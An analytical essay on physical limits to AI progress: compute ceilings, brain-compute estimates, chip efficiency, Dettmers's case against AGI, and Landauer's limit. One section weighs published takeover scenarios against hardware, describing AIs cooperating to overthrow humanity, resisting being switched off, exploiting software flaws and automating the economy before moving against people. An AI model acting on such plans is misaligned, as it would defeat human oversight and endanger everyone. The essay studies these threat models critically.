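### Years to the ceiling at present rates

Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. They also cite Epoch AI's 2026 estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Dividing the ceilings by these rates gives:

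| Sources of growth | Orders of magnitude | Years at tenfold a year | Years at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Software and better chips | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Both, plus more chips powered from Earth | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Both, plus more chips using all the Sun's output | 32 | 32 | 29 |

These aren't forecasts, partly because each source of growth has its own rate. Software efficiency has improved about threefold a year, which would use up 12 orders of magnitude in 25 years. At 50 per cent growth a year, AI's electricity use would take 28 years to grow by five orders of magnitude and 80 years to grow by 14. Chip efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, so six orders of magnitude would take 54 years. For the total to keep growing tenfold a year until it reached the ceiling, the slower sources would have to speed up.

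The 13-fold figure measures how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, and it reflects price competition as well as better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the decline at 5 to 10 times a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level of performance. Fully automated research could greatly speed up these declines, while a shortage of chips or electricity could slow them.

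### Which takeoffs the limits exclude

If $r$ stayed at 1.2 forever, the growth model would predict infinitely good software after about 11 months. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if its growth rate rises at least as fast as capability raised to some fixed power greater than 1. The paper also shows that limits on power, memory and data transfer can prevent this. Any finite ceiling on capability would also prevent it.

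Ord gives another reason to doubt that growth could become infinite in a finite time, and it applies even without a ceiling. AI improves in cycles of design, training and testing. If each cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Infinite growth would require the cycles to shrink towards zero quickly enough, for instance by taking two years, then one, then half a year and so on, for a total of four years. Ord considers it very unlikely that they could keep shrinking.

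Growth can be extremely fast without becoming infinite. If capability grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. Using up 12 orders of magnitude in a year would take tenfold growth every month, or 70 per cent every week. Ord thinks a plausible takeoff would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into rapid exponential growth once the cycles could get no shorter, and then level off.

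Thirty years of progress at recent rates would need about 30 orders of magnitude more effective compute. If Forethought's ceiling is right, software alone could not deliver that in a year. This conclusion depends on the comparison with human learning, and Davidson and Houlden think a radically new kind of AI might get around it. Three years of progress needs three orders of magnitude. Forethought's software estimate could be a billion times too high and still allow that much progress in a year.

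## What a takeover would need, compared with what physics allows

AI might be able to take over while far below any physical limit. Whether a limit could prevent a takeover depends on what it requires, and three well-known scenarios have very different requirements.

Holden Karnofsky's scenario requires the least intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AI can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and nothing more. The danger comes from the number of copies. He assumes that such an AI takes $10^{30}$ FLOP to train and $10^{14}$ FLOP/s to run. The computing power that trained it could run about 300 million copies for a year, over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, which might bring their number into the billions.

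*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In one of its two endings, robots and AIs do nearly all useful work by 2029, and a takeover follows in 2030. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, a co-author explains that misaligned AI could move against people once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The scenario therefore requires very fast industrial growth as well as very fast AI progress.

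In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much stronger AI, one that far outthinks people and invents technologies they don't have. Their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves. They add that a large advantage in one or two respects might be enough. The Spanish conquistadors, for example, had much the same brains as the people they conquered.

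### How much computing a mind takes

All three scenarios need enough computing power to run their AIs. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough to do everything a brain does in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His main method counts signals between neurons. A brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which would mean $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

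Another method scales up from image recognition. A program that labels photographs needs about $10^9$ FLOP for each one, or $10^{10}$ FLOP/s to keep up with a person who recognises ten a second. Suppose fully matching human vision on this task takes 100 times as much computing, and the task uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain. Matching the whole brain would then take $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs to this calculation "very made-up".

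He concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gives a less than 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than $10^{21}$. Both figures assume enough memory, fast enough connections and the right software, which may be very hard to write or train. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* reports a higher estimate from the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, who puts the brain's algorithms at $10^{21}$ FLOP/s or more, which he thinks rules out matching them this century.

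Today's AI provides a comparison that doesn't depend on the brain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. The rate depends on how much earlier text the model has to take into account. Those chips have a combined peak of about $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s, so a copy that writes four tokens a second, about as fast as a person talks, takes up between $10^{13}$ and $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s of capacity. The higher figure is for very long inputs, which are common when AI works as an agent. Kimi K2.6 can't do everything a remote worker can, so a human-level AI might need more, but a very capable model already runs on less than a millionth of Dettmers's figure.

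### Eight billion artificial minds

At Carlsmith's middle estimate, an AI population as large as humanity needs

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 10^{15} = 8 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

A 2026 chip gets about $10^{13}$ FLOP/J, so running the AI population on such chips would take 800 gigawatts, a quarter of the world's electricity use. At Landauer's limit, with ten bits erased per FLOP, it would take about 230 kilowatts, roughly the power of a large car engine.

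The 800 gigawatts assume the newest chips and low-precision arithmetic. They also leave out cooling and other equipment, which about double a data centre's power draw, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. OpenAI's computers give a more realistic figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had the computing power of 1.7 million H100 chips and used 1.9 gigawatts. An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second, which gives the whole fleet an efficiency of $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/J. At that efficiency, eight billion minds would need 4,500 gigawatts, more than all the electricity the world uses.

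The computing installed in 2026 is easier to estimate than the computing a mind needs. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the largest AI data centres counted by Epoch AI hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's AI computing in July 2026. The world total is therefore about 44 million H100-equivalents, or $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s.

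| FLOP/s per mind | Power for 8 billion, 2026 chips alone | Power for 8 billion, OpenAI's 2025 fleet | Power for 8 billion, Landauer's limit | Minds the July 2026 stock could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 8 GW | 45 GW | 2.3 kW | 9 billion |
| $10^{15}$ | 800 GW | 4,500 GW | 230 kW | 90 million |
| $10^{17}$ | 80,000 GW | 450,000 GW | 23 MW | 900,000 |
| $10^{21}$ | $8 \times 10^8$ GW | $4.5 \times 10^9$ GW | 230 GW | 90 |

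If Carlsmith's lowest estimate is right, the world already has enough chips to run one artificial mind for every person. At his highest estimate, eight billion minds on 2026 chips would need four times as much energy as people use for all purposes. At Dettmers's figure, they would need almost five times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Landauer's limit doesn't exclude any of these populations, since at that limit none would need more than 7 per cent of the electricity the world uses.

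The scenarios don't depend on engineers getting close to Landauer's limit, which may never happen. Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/J for present transistor technology. At that efficiency, eight billion minds at the middle estimate would need 1.7 gigawatts. According to Ostrovsky, that is the planned capacity of the first phase of a Meta data centre due to open in early 2028.

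### The first two scenarios against the hardware

Karnofsky's scenario starts with 300 million AI copies, far fewer than eight billion minds. At his figure of $10^{14}$ FLOP/s each, they need a third of the computing capacity installed by July 2026. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, they need about three times the July 2026 total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the world would have enough for even the higher figure by late 2027.

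But no single company would own all those chips, and Karnofsky's figure of 300 million assumes that training takes a very large amount of computing. If human-level AI took only $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP to train, about as much as the biggest runs of 2026, the same amount of computing would run only 600,000 copies for a year. A developer could also run copies on its other chips. OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025 could have run 34 million copies at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s each, if the software had existed and the chips had run at their peak speed. Chips often run well below that speed when they generate text, because they wait for data from memory.

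Hardware has grown faster than *AI 2027* assumed. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* projected that it would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. If the July 2026 estimate is right and growth continues at 2.6-fold a year, the world will reach that total around mid-2027. That much hardware is enough for 200 million minds at the middle brain estimate.

Robots are a harder requirement. If output of humanoid robots keeps doubling every six months, manufacturers will make about four million in 2029. That is very few for an economy that has to survive without human workers. The scenario requires robot production to grow much faster than it does now, or other machines to do most of the work. No known law of physics forbids this, but estimates of how fast factories could copy themselves assume abundant robot labour, which would first have to be built.

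### Minds that think 10,000 times faster

Yudkowsky and Soares base their figure for speed on a comparison of parts. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while they put the fastest neurons at about a hundred firings a second. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, a machine could think

$$\frac{10^9}{1{,}000 \times 100} = 10{,}000$$

times as fast as a person. Some neurons can fire nearer a thousand times a second, which would reduce the advantage to a thousandfold.

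The speed of light allows a machine to think 10,000 times as fast as a human, doing 27 years of thinking in a day. A machine 45 metres wide, the size of a large building, could pass signals from side to side 10,000 times as often as a brain does. If human thought takes $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the machine would need $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, or about a thousand 2026 chips drawing a megawatt in total.

Current AI cannot run a single train of thought that fast, because delays on the chips and in the network limit a large language model to little more than a hundred times the speed of speech. Going much faster would take different hardware or a different kind of model.

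Yudkowsky and Soares also mention minds that are millions or even billions of times faster than people. At a billion times human speed, the limits do matter. To stay as closely connected as a brain, the machine would have to fit into a ball less than half a millimetre across. If it did $10^{15}$ operations for each second of human thought and erased ten bits in each operation, it would give off at least 29 kilowatts of heat at room temperature. Each square centimetre of its surface would give off about 700 times as much heat as the same area of the Sun's surface. Reversible computing could reduce the heat, but it works by running slowly. But none of the three scenarios needs a mind this fast.

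### Foresight, experiments and codes

Other limits apply to what an AI can work out, however much power it has.

| What a limit rules out | Karnofsky | *AI 2027* | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prediction far ahead in a chaotic system | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only if the plan is one long, delicate chain of events |
| Settling a question about nature that existing data leave open, without new observations | Not needed | Not needed if the AIs have laboratories and robots | Needed if an entirely new technology has to work the first time |
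| Breaking a strong code by trying every key | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Karnofsky's AIs can do only what skilled people do, so a limit that made their plans impossible would also have stopped human armies and companies. The AIs in *AI 2027* gain power over several years by being useful, and can change their plans as they go. By 2029 in that story, everyone knows the AIs would easily win a conflict, so the outcome no longer depends on predicting anyone's exact response. The chaos in human brains, which may prevent an AI from planning one person's behaviour far in advance, therefore gives little protection in either scenario.

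The need for experiments constrains the third scenario most. If a new technology requires 20 experiments in sequence, each lasting a month, even a mind 10,000 times as fast as a person's has to wait 20 months. During that time it depends on laboratories and suppliers that people may be able to watch or shut down. A plan that skips the experiments is much less likely to work.

But a superintelligence could choose a technology that is close to existing ones or quick to test. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think an AI would need to be superior in every way. So their scenario could still end in a takeover if new technology took years, though people would have more time to respond.

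Encryption provides even less protection, because an AI wouldn't have to try every key to get into a computer. It could exploit flaws in ordinary software, which Karnofsky considers widespread, and AI has already found weaknesses in some encryption methods.

Physical limits do little to rule out a takeover that relies on large numbers of AIs or on fast thinking. They are a stronger objection to one that needs long, exact predictions or untested technology. Even a physically possible takeover may be unlikely. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate with one another and try to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would to later essays. He thinks a large population of AIs could probably find a way to stop people from switching them off. Whether they could depends on how well people guard and monitor their computers, which cannot be calculated from FLOP per joule.

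## The unstated premises between a limit and a conclusion

Two people can accept the same physical limit and still reach opposite conclusions about AI. They usually disagree about an empirical claim that connects the limit to the conclusion, and often neither of them has stated it. Five of these hidden premises come up repeatedly:

| Hidden premise | What it claims | An argument that relies on it |
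|---|---|---|
| Conversion | A given amount of a resource produces a given amount of ability | Computing power will grow a thousandfold, so AI will become a thousand times better at research. |
| Necessity | The outcome requires the limited resource | Nobody can predict a brain for long, so an AI can't manipulate people. |
| No detour | No substitute or easier route exists | Exact solutions to the equations of chemistry are out of reach, so AI can't design new materials. |
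| Approach | Engineers will come near the ceiling, or they won't | Landauer's limit is far above today's chips, so chips will become a million times more efficient. |
| Human ceiling | People are already close to the limit | Brains are about as efficient as computers can be, so machines have little room to surpass them. |

A single argument can rely on several unstated premises. In arguing against a fast takeoff, for example, Naam assumed both that designing a mind is at least as hard as simulating molecules and that no shortcut exists.

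### Dettmers's case against AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that people who expect it forget that computation is physical. His argument has six steps:

1. Moving data costs more than doing arithmetic on it, and smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper faster than they make movement cheaper.
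2. The transformer is already close to the best physical balance between the two.
3. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as less precise arithmetic, and those have run out.
4. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to provide them, but now developers have to pay for them.
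5. Scaling up AI will therefore become physically infeasible after one or perhaps two more years.
6. A superintelligence couldn't escape this, because it would find little left to improve in chips, transformers or the software that runs them.

Dettmers also defines AGI to include physical work, and he thinks the data for training robots is too expensive to collect. An AI that could do every office job would not meet his definition, but it would be enough for Karnofsky's takeover scenario.

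Dettmers thinks AI is useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text. He added that a model had used his dictated thoughts to write more than 95 per cent of his essay against AGI.

### Physics and engineering in the argument

The claim about moving data rests on physics. A signal takes time and energy to travel along a wire, so a chip keeps the data it uses most in small memories nearby, called caches. Hennessy, in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, lists the energy used by each operation on an older generation of chips. A 16-bit multiplication took 1.1 picojoules, while a read took 10 from the nearest cache, 100 from the largest cache, and 1,300 to 2,600 from a separate memory chip. Dettmers points out that all the caches use the same technology, and that the larger ones are slower because they are further away.

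The resources needed to move data depend on engineering. Dettmers writes that they grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire, because doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and its capacitance. But designers place amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow only in proportion to the length.

Engineers can also move less data. Taalas builds a model's parameters permanently into a chip's circuits, and the chip uses about a tenth of the power a GPU needs for the same model. But the chip can't run a different model, and it still has to move the intermediate results of every conversation.

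The claim that the transformer is nearly optimal is an engineering judgement. It would follow from physics if someone proved that no other design could do the same work while moving less data, but Dettmers gives no such proof.

His claim about GPUs is about the engineering of 2025, and newer chips partly support it. A leading chip in 2026 performs about seven times as many operations per joule as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. If the newer chip's figure is for 4-bit operations and the H100's is for 16-bit ones, lower precision accounts for about a factor of four and all other improvements for less than a factor of two. Precision can't fall much further, because a number needs at least one bit. Memory is also improving slowly. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, says in StationLM's *Reiner Pope* that the fast memory beside AI chips is "not getting hugely better".

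But slow improvement doesn't show that chips have reached a physical limit. Nvidia makes Rubin, its next generation of chips, with a process that fits about 1.4 times as many transistors into each square millimetre. Ho and colleagues estimated that present transistor technology could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, though their estimate leaves out the energy used to fetch data from separate memory chips.

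### Fu's reply

Dan Fu leads the team that writes low-level GPU programs at Together AI, a company that sells AI computing. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply to arguments like Dettmers's. Fu says that large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that chips running finished models often use less than 10 per cent. He also argues that existing models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on old hardware and had hardly begun to use clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips.

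Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would make training at most five times faster. Using 4-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit might double that, giving the tenfold gain Fu expects. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so the unused capacity is worth roughly one year of progress.

The low figures also support Dettmers to some extent, because chips often sit idle while they wait for data. Suppose a chip can perform $10^{16}$ FLOP/s and read 8 terabytes a second from its memory. To write one token, it has to read every parameter that the model uses. A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte and needs two operations, so reading at full speed keeps the chip busy with only

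$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{0.5} \times 2 = 3.2 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

or 0.3 per cent of its peak. If the chip answers 300 people at once, it can use each parameter 300 times for every read and come close to full speed. However, it must also read a separate record of each conversation so far, and serving more people doesn't reduce that cost. Better software can therefore recover much of the unused capacity, but probably not all of it.

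In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast, the two men discussed their essays. Dettmers stressed the von Neumann bottleneck, the traffic between a computer's processor and its separate memory, while Fu stressed how much performance better software could still recover.

### The year after the essay

Dettmers had suggested that AI might stop improving in meaningful ways after Google's Gemini. But AI kept improving, and ten months after the essay, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

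His deadline for scaling is the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, but much of that growth came from spending, as he would expect. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year while spending grows 2.5-fold. At that rate, spending would rise almost a hundredfold in five years, and investors may well refuse to fund that. This limit is financial, though, and could rise if AI earned enough.

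The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that nothing can substitute for better hardware. Dettmers's own research is a counterexample, because it improved a model's results without a faster chip. In 2024 he worked with a small model that fixed almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects. He noticed that the model often misspelled the names of functions it tried to look up. Adding a program that found the closest real name raised the model's score to 7 per cent. Repairing badly formatted commands raised it to 14 per cent, and further fixes brought it to 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that the much larger GPT-4o scored at the time.

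In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask argues that if a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computing, roughly 90 per cent of what the old one used was waste. Past savings show that a limit on hardware need not limit what AI can do, though they don't show how much waste remains. Dettmers accepts part of this, since he warns that better software could devalue the leading companies' hardware. If software can advance that fast, a halt in GPU progress is weak evidence that AI progress will stop.

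### From "physics allows it" to "AI will do it"

Others argue in the opposite direction, inferring that something will be achieved because no physical barrier prevents it. The physicist David Deutsch gives the most general version in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. As *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him, any physical transformation that the laws of nature do not forbid "is achievable, given the right knowledge". He reasons that if something stayed impossible no matter what anyone knew, that regularity would itself be a law of nature.

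John Horgan wrote *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* in Scientific American. Deutsch criticises Horgan's book *The End of Science*, but Horgan often agreed with Deutsch, or at least hoped he was right.

The claim depends heavily on the words "given the right knowledge". *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the objection that it sounds like a tautology, because it seems to say only that people can solve a problem if they know how. The claim does rule out barriers other than laws and gaps in knowledge. But it gives no date, price or guarantee of success, and it applies equally to every side, since no known law forbids either an AI taking over the world or people building an AI that never tries to.

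The engineer Eric Drexler made a more specific argument, which he calls exploratory engineering. He designs a device that nobody can build yet and uses known physics to calculate what it could do. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes the result as a lower bound on the abilities of future technology, because later engineers may find something better.

Drexler's favourite example is the rocket. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed a rocket gains from the speed of its exhaust, $v_e$, and its mass before and after burning its fuel:

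$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The exhaust from burning hydrogen with oxygen leaves the engine at about 4.4 kilometres a second. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times ($e^{9.4/4.4}$) as much before the burn as after it, so propellant must make up 88 per cent of its launch weight. Anyone with those figures could have done this calculation in 1903, but engineers lacked the experience and metalworking to build such a large, light vehicle.

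Drexler applied the same method to nanotechnology, specifically machines that build products atom by atom. He also proposed a general law, quoted in Edge's *Drexler's Law*: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law". This states the approach premise openly, but it has exceptions. Physics allows supersonic airliners, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, but today's airliners are slower because supersonic flight was loud and expensive.

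### Knowledge, cost and time

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, written 27 years after Drexler's first book, Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics and agrees that the limits on manufacturing are many orders of magnitude above present technology. But he objects that the method gives little indication of how soon anyone will reach those limits, and he warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance". Drexler's conclusions would still hold if technology kept improving at its present rate for centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia. Hanson guesses that engineers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in those 27 years and had one to three centuries still to go.

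One reader replied that Hanson's estimate made sense only if human minds did the work, and that machine intelligence could speed the work up. The objection is fair, but the size of the speedup depends on how much of the work is thinking. Faster thinking helps less if most of the work is building and testing.

The history of computers shows that a machine can be possible long before anyone builds it. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* notes that inventors knew about the electrical relay in the 1820s and about programmable mechanical computers a few years later. Nobody combined the two into a general-purpose computer until around 1940. Drexler lectured on his method in 2013, and Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013) describes the questions the method can answer as "limited yet illuminating".

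Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, treating the speed of existing transistors as a lower bound on what physics allows. They say the calculation covers only how fast a sequence of steps could run, not how many operations it takes to simulate a neuron. Someone still has to work out which steps produce thought, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to become much faster than people soon after that happens, as calculators did. The calculation counters the idea that human speed is a physical maximum, but their claim that machines will reach such speeds also relies on the history of other computers.

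In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power matters more than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. An AI could therefore become far more capable without becoming powerful, if people controlled what it could reach.

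They add that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but that took more than two decades because developers couldn't let the cars crash millions of times. Experiments on medicines or economic policy are even more limited because they can harm people.

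This is a good objection to the step from ability to power, but it doesn't show that the step will fail. AI can also use tools and accumulated knowledge, and companies already give it access to computers and money. Whether it gains power depends partly on how much access people choose to give it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the human-ceiling premise. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance sets a limit that people have nearly reached. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI outperformed elite debaters and professional fundraisers, show that people are well below the limit in ordinary persuasion, but they don't settle the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected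 that giving part of a bonus to charity doesn't test this, since people often donate voluntarily.

### The brain as proof and as yardstick

People usually estimate how much computing, energy or learning an AI needs by comparing it with the human brain, their only example of general intelligence. These estimates therefore depend on an analogy, while a law of physics does not.

The brain runs on 20 watts and fits inside a skull, so physics must allow human-level thought at that size and power. This holds even if the brain bears little resemblance to a machine. If Carlsmith is right that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would match the brain, that much computing is enough for human-level thought with the right software.

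The computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound on what a machine needs for a task the brain can do, and a better method may need far less. A person doing long division uses a whole brain, while a pocket calculator gets the same answer in a few hundred operations. Dettmers's older argument is that AI can't match the brain this century because the brain performs at least $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. That conclusion needs a lower bound on the computation intelligence requires, which even a perfect measurement of the brain wouldn't provide.

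A machine with worse learning methods than a person's may need more computing to gain the same abilities. By Forethought's estimate of the computing involved in human learning, the largest training runs of 2026 use about 2,000 times as much as a person's brain does in its first 30 years, and the resulting models still can't do everything people can.

The choice of estimate can decide whether a scenario is feasible. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it, scenarios in which AI replaces human workers with robots would not be feasible. At that requirement, the roughly 44 million H100-equivalents installed by July 2026 could control only 4,400 robots. By Carlsmith's estimate, a single H100 could run two human-level minds.

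In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary and that digital computers are close to theirs. He writes that a primate's food supply predicts its number of neurons almost exactly. Cooking gave humans enough energy for larger brains, he says, but a pregnant woman could not feed a baby whose brain was larger still. But this boundary comes from what a human body can digest, which does not limit a one-gigawatt data centre that draws as much power as 50 million brains.

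The most detailed forecast to use the brain as a yardstick was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. Cotra used several methods, most of them based on brains, to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AGI. One method counted all the computing done by animals' brains during evolution, about $10^{45}$ FLOP. She then averaged the estimates and calculated when developers could afford that much computing, which put AGI around the 2050s.

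Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that date implausibly late and attributes the error mostly to the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training 30 per cent more efficient each year, based largely on one study of image recognition, but the actual gain was about 200 per cent. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. At that rate, growing by the twelve orders of magnitude in question takes 12 years rather than 22.

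At such rates, errors in estimating how much computing AGI needs matter less than they seem to. If an estimate is ten times too low, AGI comes about two years later than predicted at the slower rate and one year later at the faster one. Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power is a million times Carlsmith's. If AGI needed a million times more computing, it would come about six years later at the faster rate, as long as growth continued.

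*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computing AGI requires was the hard part of the forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can check that estimate directly until someone builds an AGI, but one of its inputs already looks weak. Cotra had estimated that machine-learning methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment reported in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph, who also worked on the limits to training runs, objected that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020. They are also inconsistent, since kidneys outperform dialysis machines while solar panels outperform leaves.

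The brain shows at most that human-level intelligence is possible. No known object thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person or invents a century's technology in a year. To argue that AI could do such things, Yudkowsky and Soares have to combine calculations about hardware with a precedent, the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which a modest advantage was enough to win.

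## When a limit is too loose to tell us anything

A limit is informative if it rules out outcomes that a reasonable person thought possible. Whether it does depends on what that person expected as well as on the physics. If the limit lies beyond every outcome that people took seriously, we learn nothing from it, even if the argument for it states all its premises.

### A test for limits

Suppose someone thinks effective compute could grow by anywhere from 0 to 30 more orders of magnitude, with every value in that range equally likely. If they then accept a ceiling of 23, Forethought's estimate for growth powered from Earth, they rule out everything above 23, which they had given a probability of 7/30, or about 23 per cent. The remaining probabilities must still add up to 100 per cent, so each remaining value becomes 30/23, or about 1.3, times as likely. A ceiling of 57 would change nothing,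 because they had already ruled out growth beyond 30. Neither ceiling would change the estimate of someone who had already ruled out growth beyond 10.

An informative ceiling may still barely change the answer to the question people care about. For example, growth of three orders of magnitude would equal three years of recent progress. The first person gave a 90 per cent chance of at least that much growth before accepting the ceiling of 23 orders of magnitude, and a chance of 20/23, or 87 per cent, afterwards.

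People can also doubt a ceiling. If someone with the same even spread of belief gives a probability $q$ that a ceiling at $c$ orders of magnitude holds, it removes a share of their belief equal to

$$q\left(1 - \frac{c}{30}\right)$$

for any $c$ up to 30. This assumes that their doubts about the ceiling have nothing to do with how far they expect growth to go.

| Ceiling, in orders of magnitude | Confidence that it holds | Share of belief removed |
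|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100% | 0% |
| 23 | 100% | 23% |
| 23 | 60% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |

The ceiling at 23 is uncertain, because about half of it is a guess about software. But even if it were certain, it would change this person's forecast less than a ceiling at 10 that had a 50% chance of being right.

### Landauer's limit as a firebreak

The forum post *which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was* argued in 2022 that AI would advance gradually, partly because of Landauer's limit. In the comments, its author called the limit a "firebreak" against a fast takeoff, because a mildly superhuman AI would need more energy to do more computing, and nobody can expand the energy supply in hours or weeks. The author expected that a takeover would need several years, and said the argument assumed little more than ordinary computers and thermodynamics.

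Gwern, whose essay on computational complexity made a similar complaint about NP-hardness, replied that fundamental physics gives only "vacuous bounds". For example, Gwern multiplied Lloyd's limit for one kilogram by the mass of the Earth. The result is about $3 \times 10^{75}$ operations a second, 57 orders of magnitude above the fastest computers of the time. Gwern had first written $3 \times 10^{65}$, an error of ten orders of magnitude that made no difference to the argument, and then asked in a footnote whether the reader had noticed.

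Gwern also asked what ten more orders of magnitude would let an AI do, and how anyone would know. Gwern thought the laws of physics mattered least to the firebreak argument, even though they are its most reliable part.

The post argued that Gwern had used the wrong limit. Lloyd's number applies to quantum computers, and the post put Landauer's limit on ordinary, irreversible computers about 35 orders of magnitude lower. It considered quantum or reversible computers unlikely to be practical before 2100, but conceded that the argument would fail if they were.

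Landauer's limit is far tighter than Lloyd's for the machines it covers, but the size of the gap depends on the power supply. A one-kilogram computer running on a kilowatt could erase at most $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ bits a second, which is 27 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. A gap of 35 orders of magnitude would require running it on about 15 millionths of a watt.

But even the tighter limit is too loose to hold AI back. If each FLOP erases ten bits, chips could become about three million times as efficient as they are in 2026, and a data centre could do that much more computing on the same power. The argument works only if computers are already near the limit. The post claims that they can now get "very close" to it, citing Cannell's essay on the brain, but it also says that the essay's most pessimistic conclusions are probably wrong. Another commenter pointed out that the argument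 assumes a fixed relationship between computing and ability, although an AI might design a better architecture.

The stronger part of the author's case doesn't depend on Landauer's limit. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, which would slow any takeoff that relied on more hardware. Gwern joked that an intelligence explosion that took a week instead of a day would still be an explosion, but this doesn't answer someone who expects it to take years. Gwern was right about the thermodynamics, and the author may have been right about the pace of construction. That pace is an engineering constraint, though, and it doesn't limit improvements in software.

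### DeepMind's list of limits

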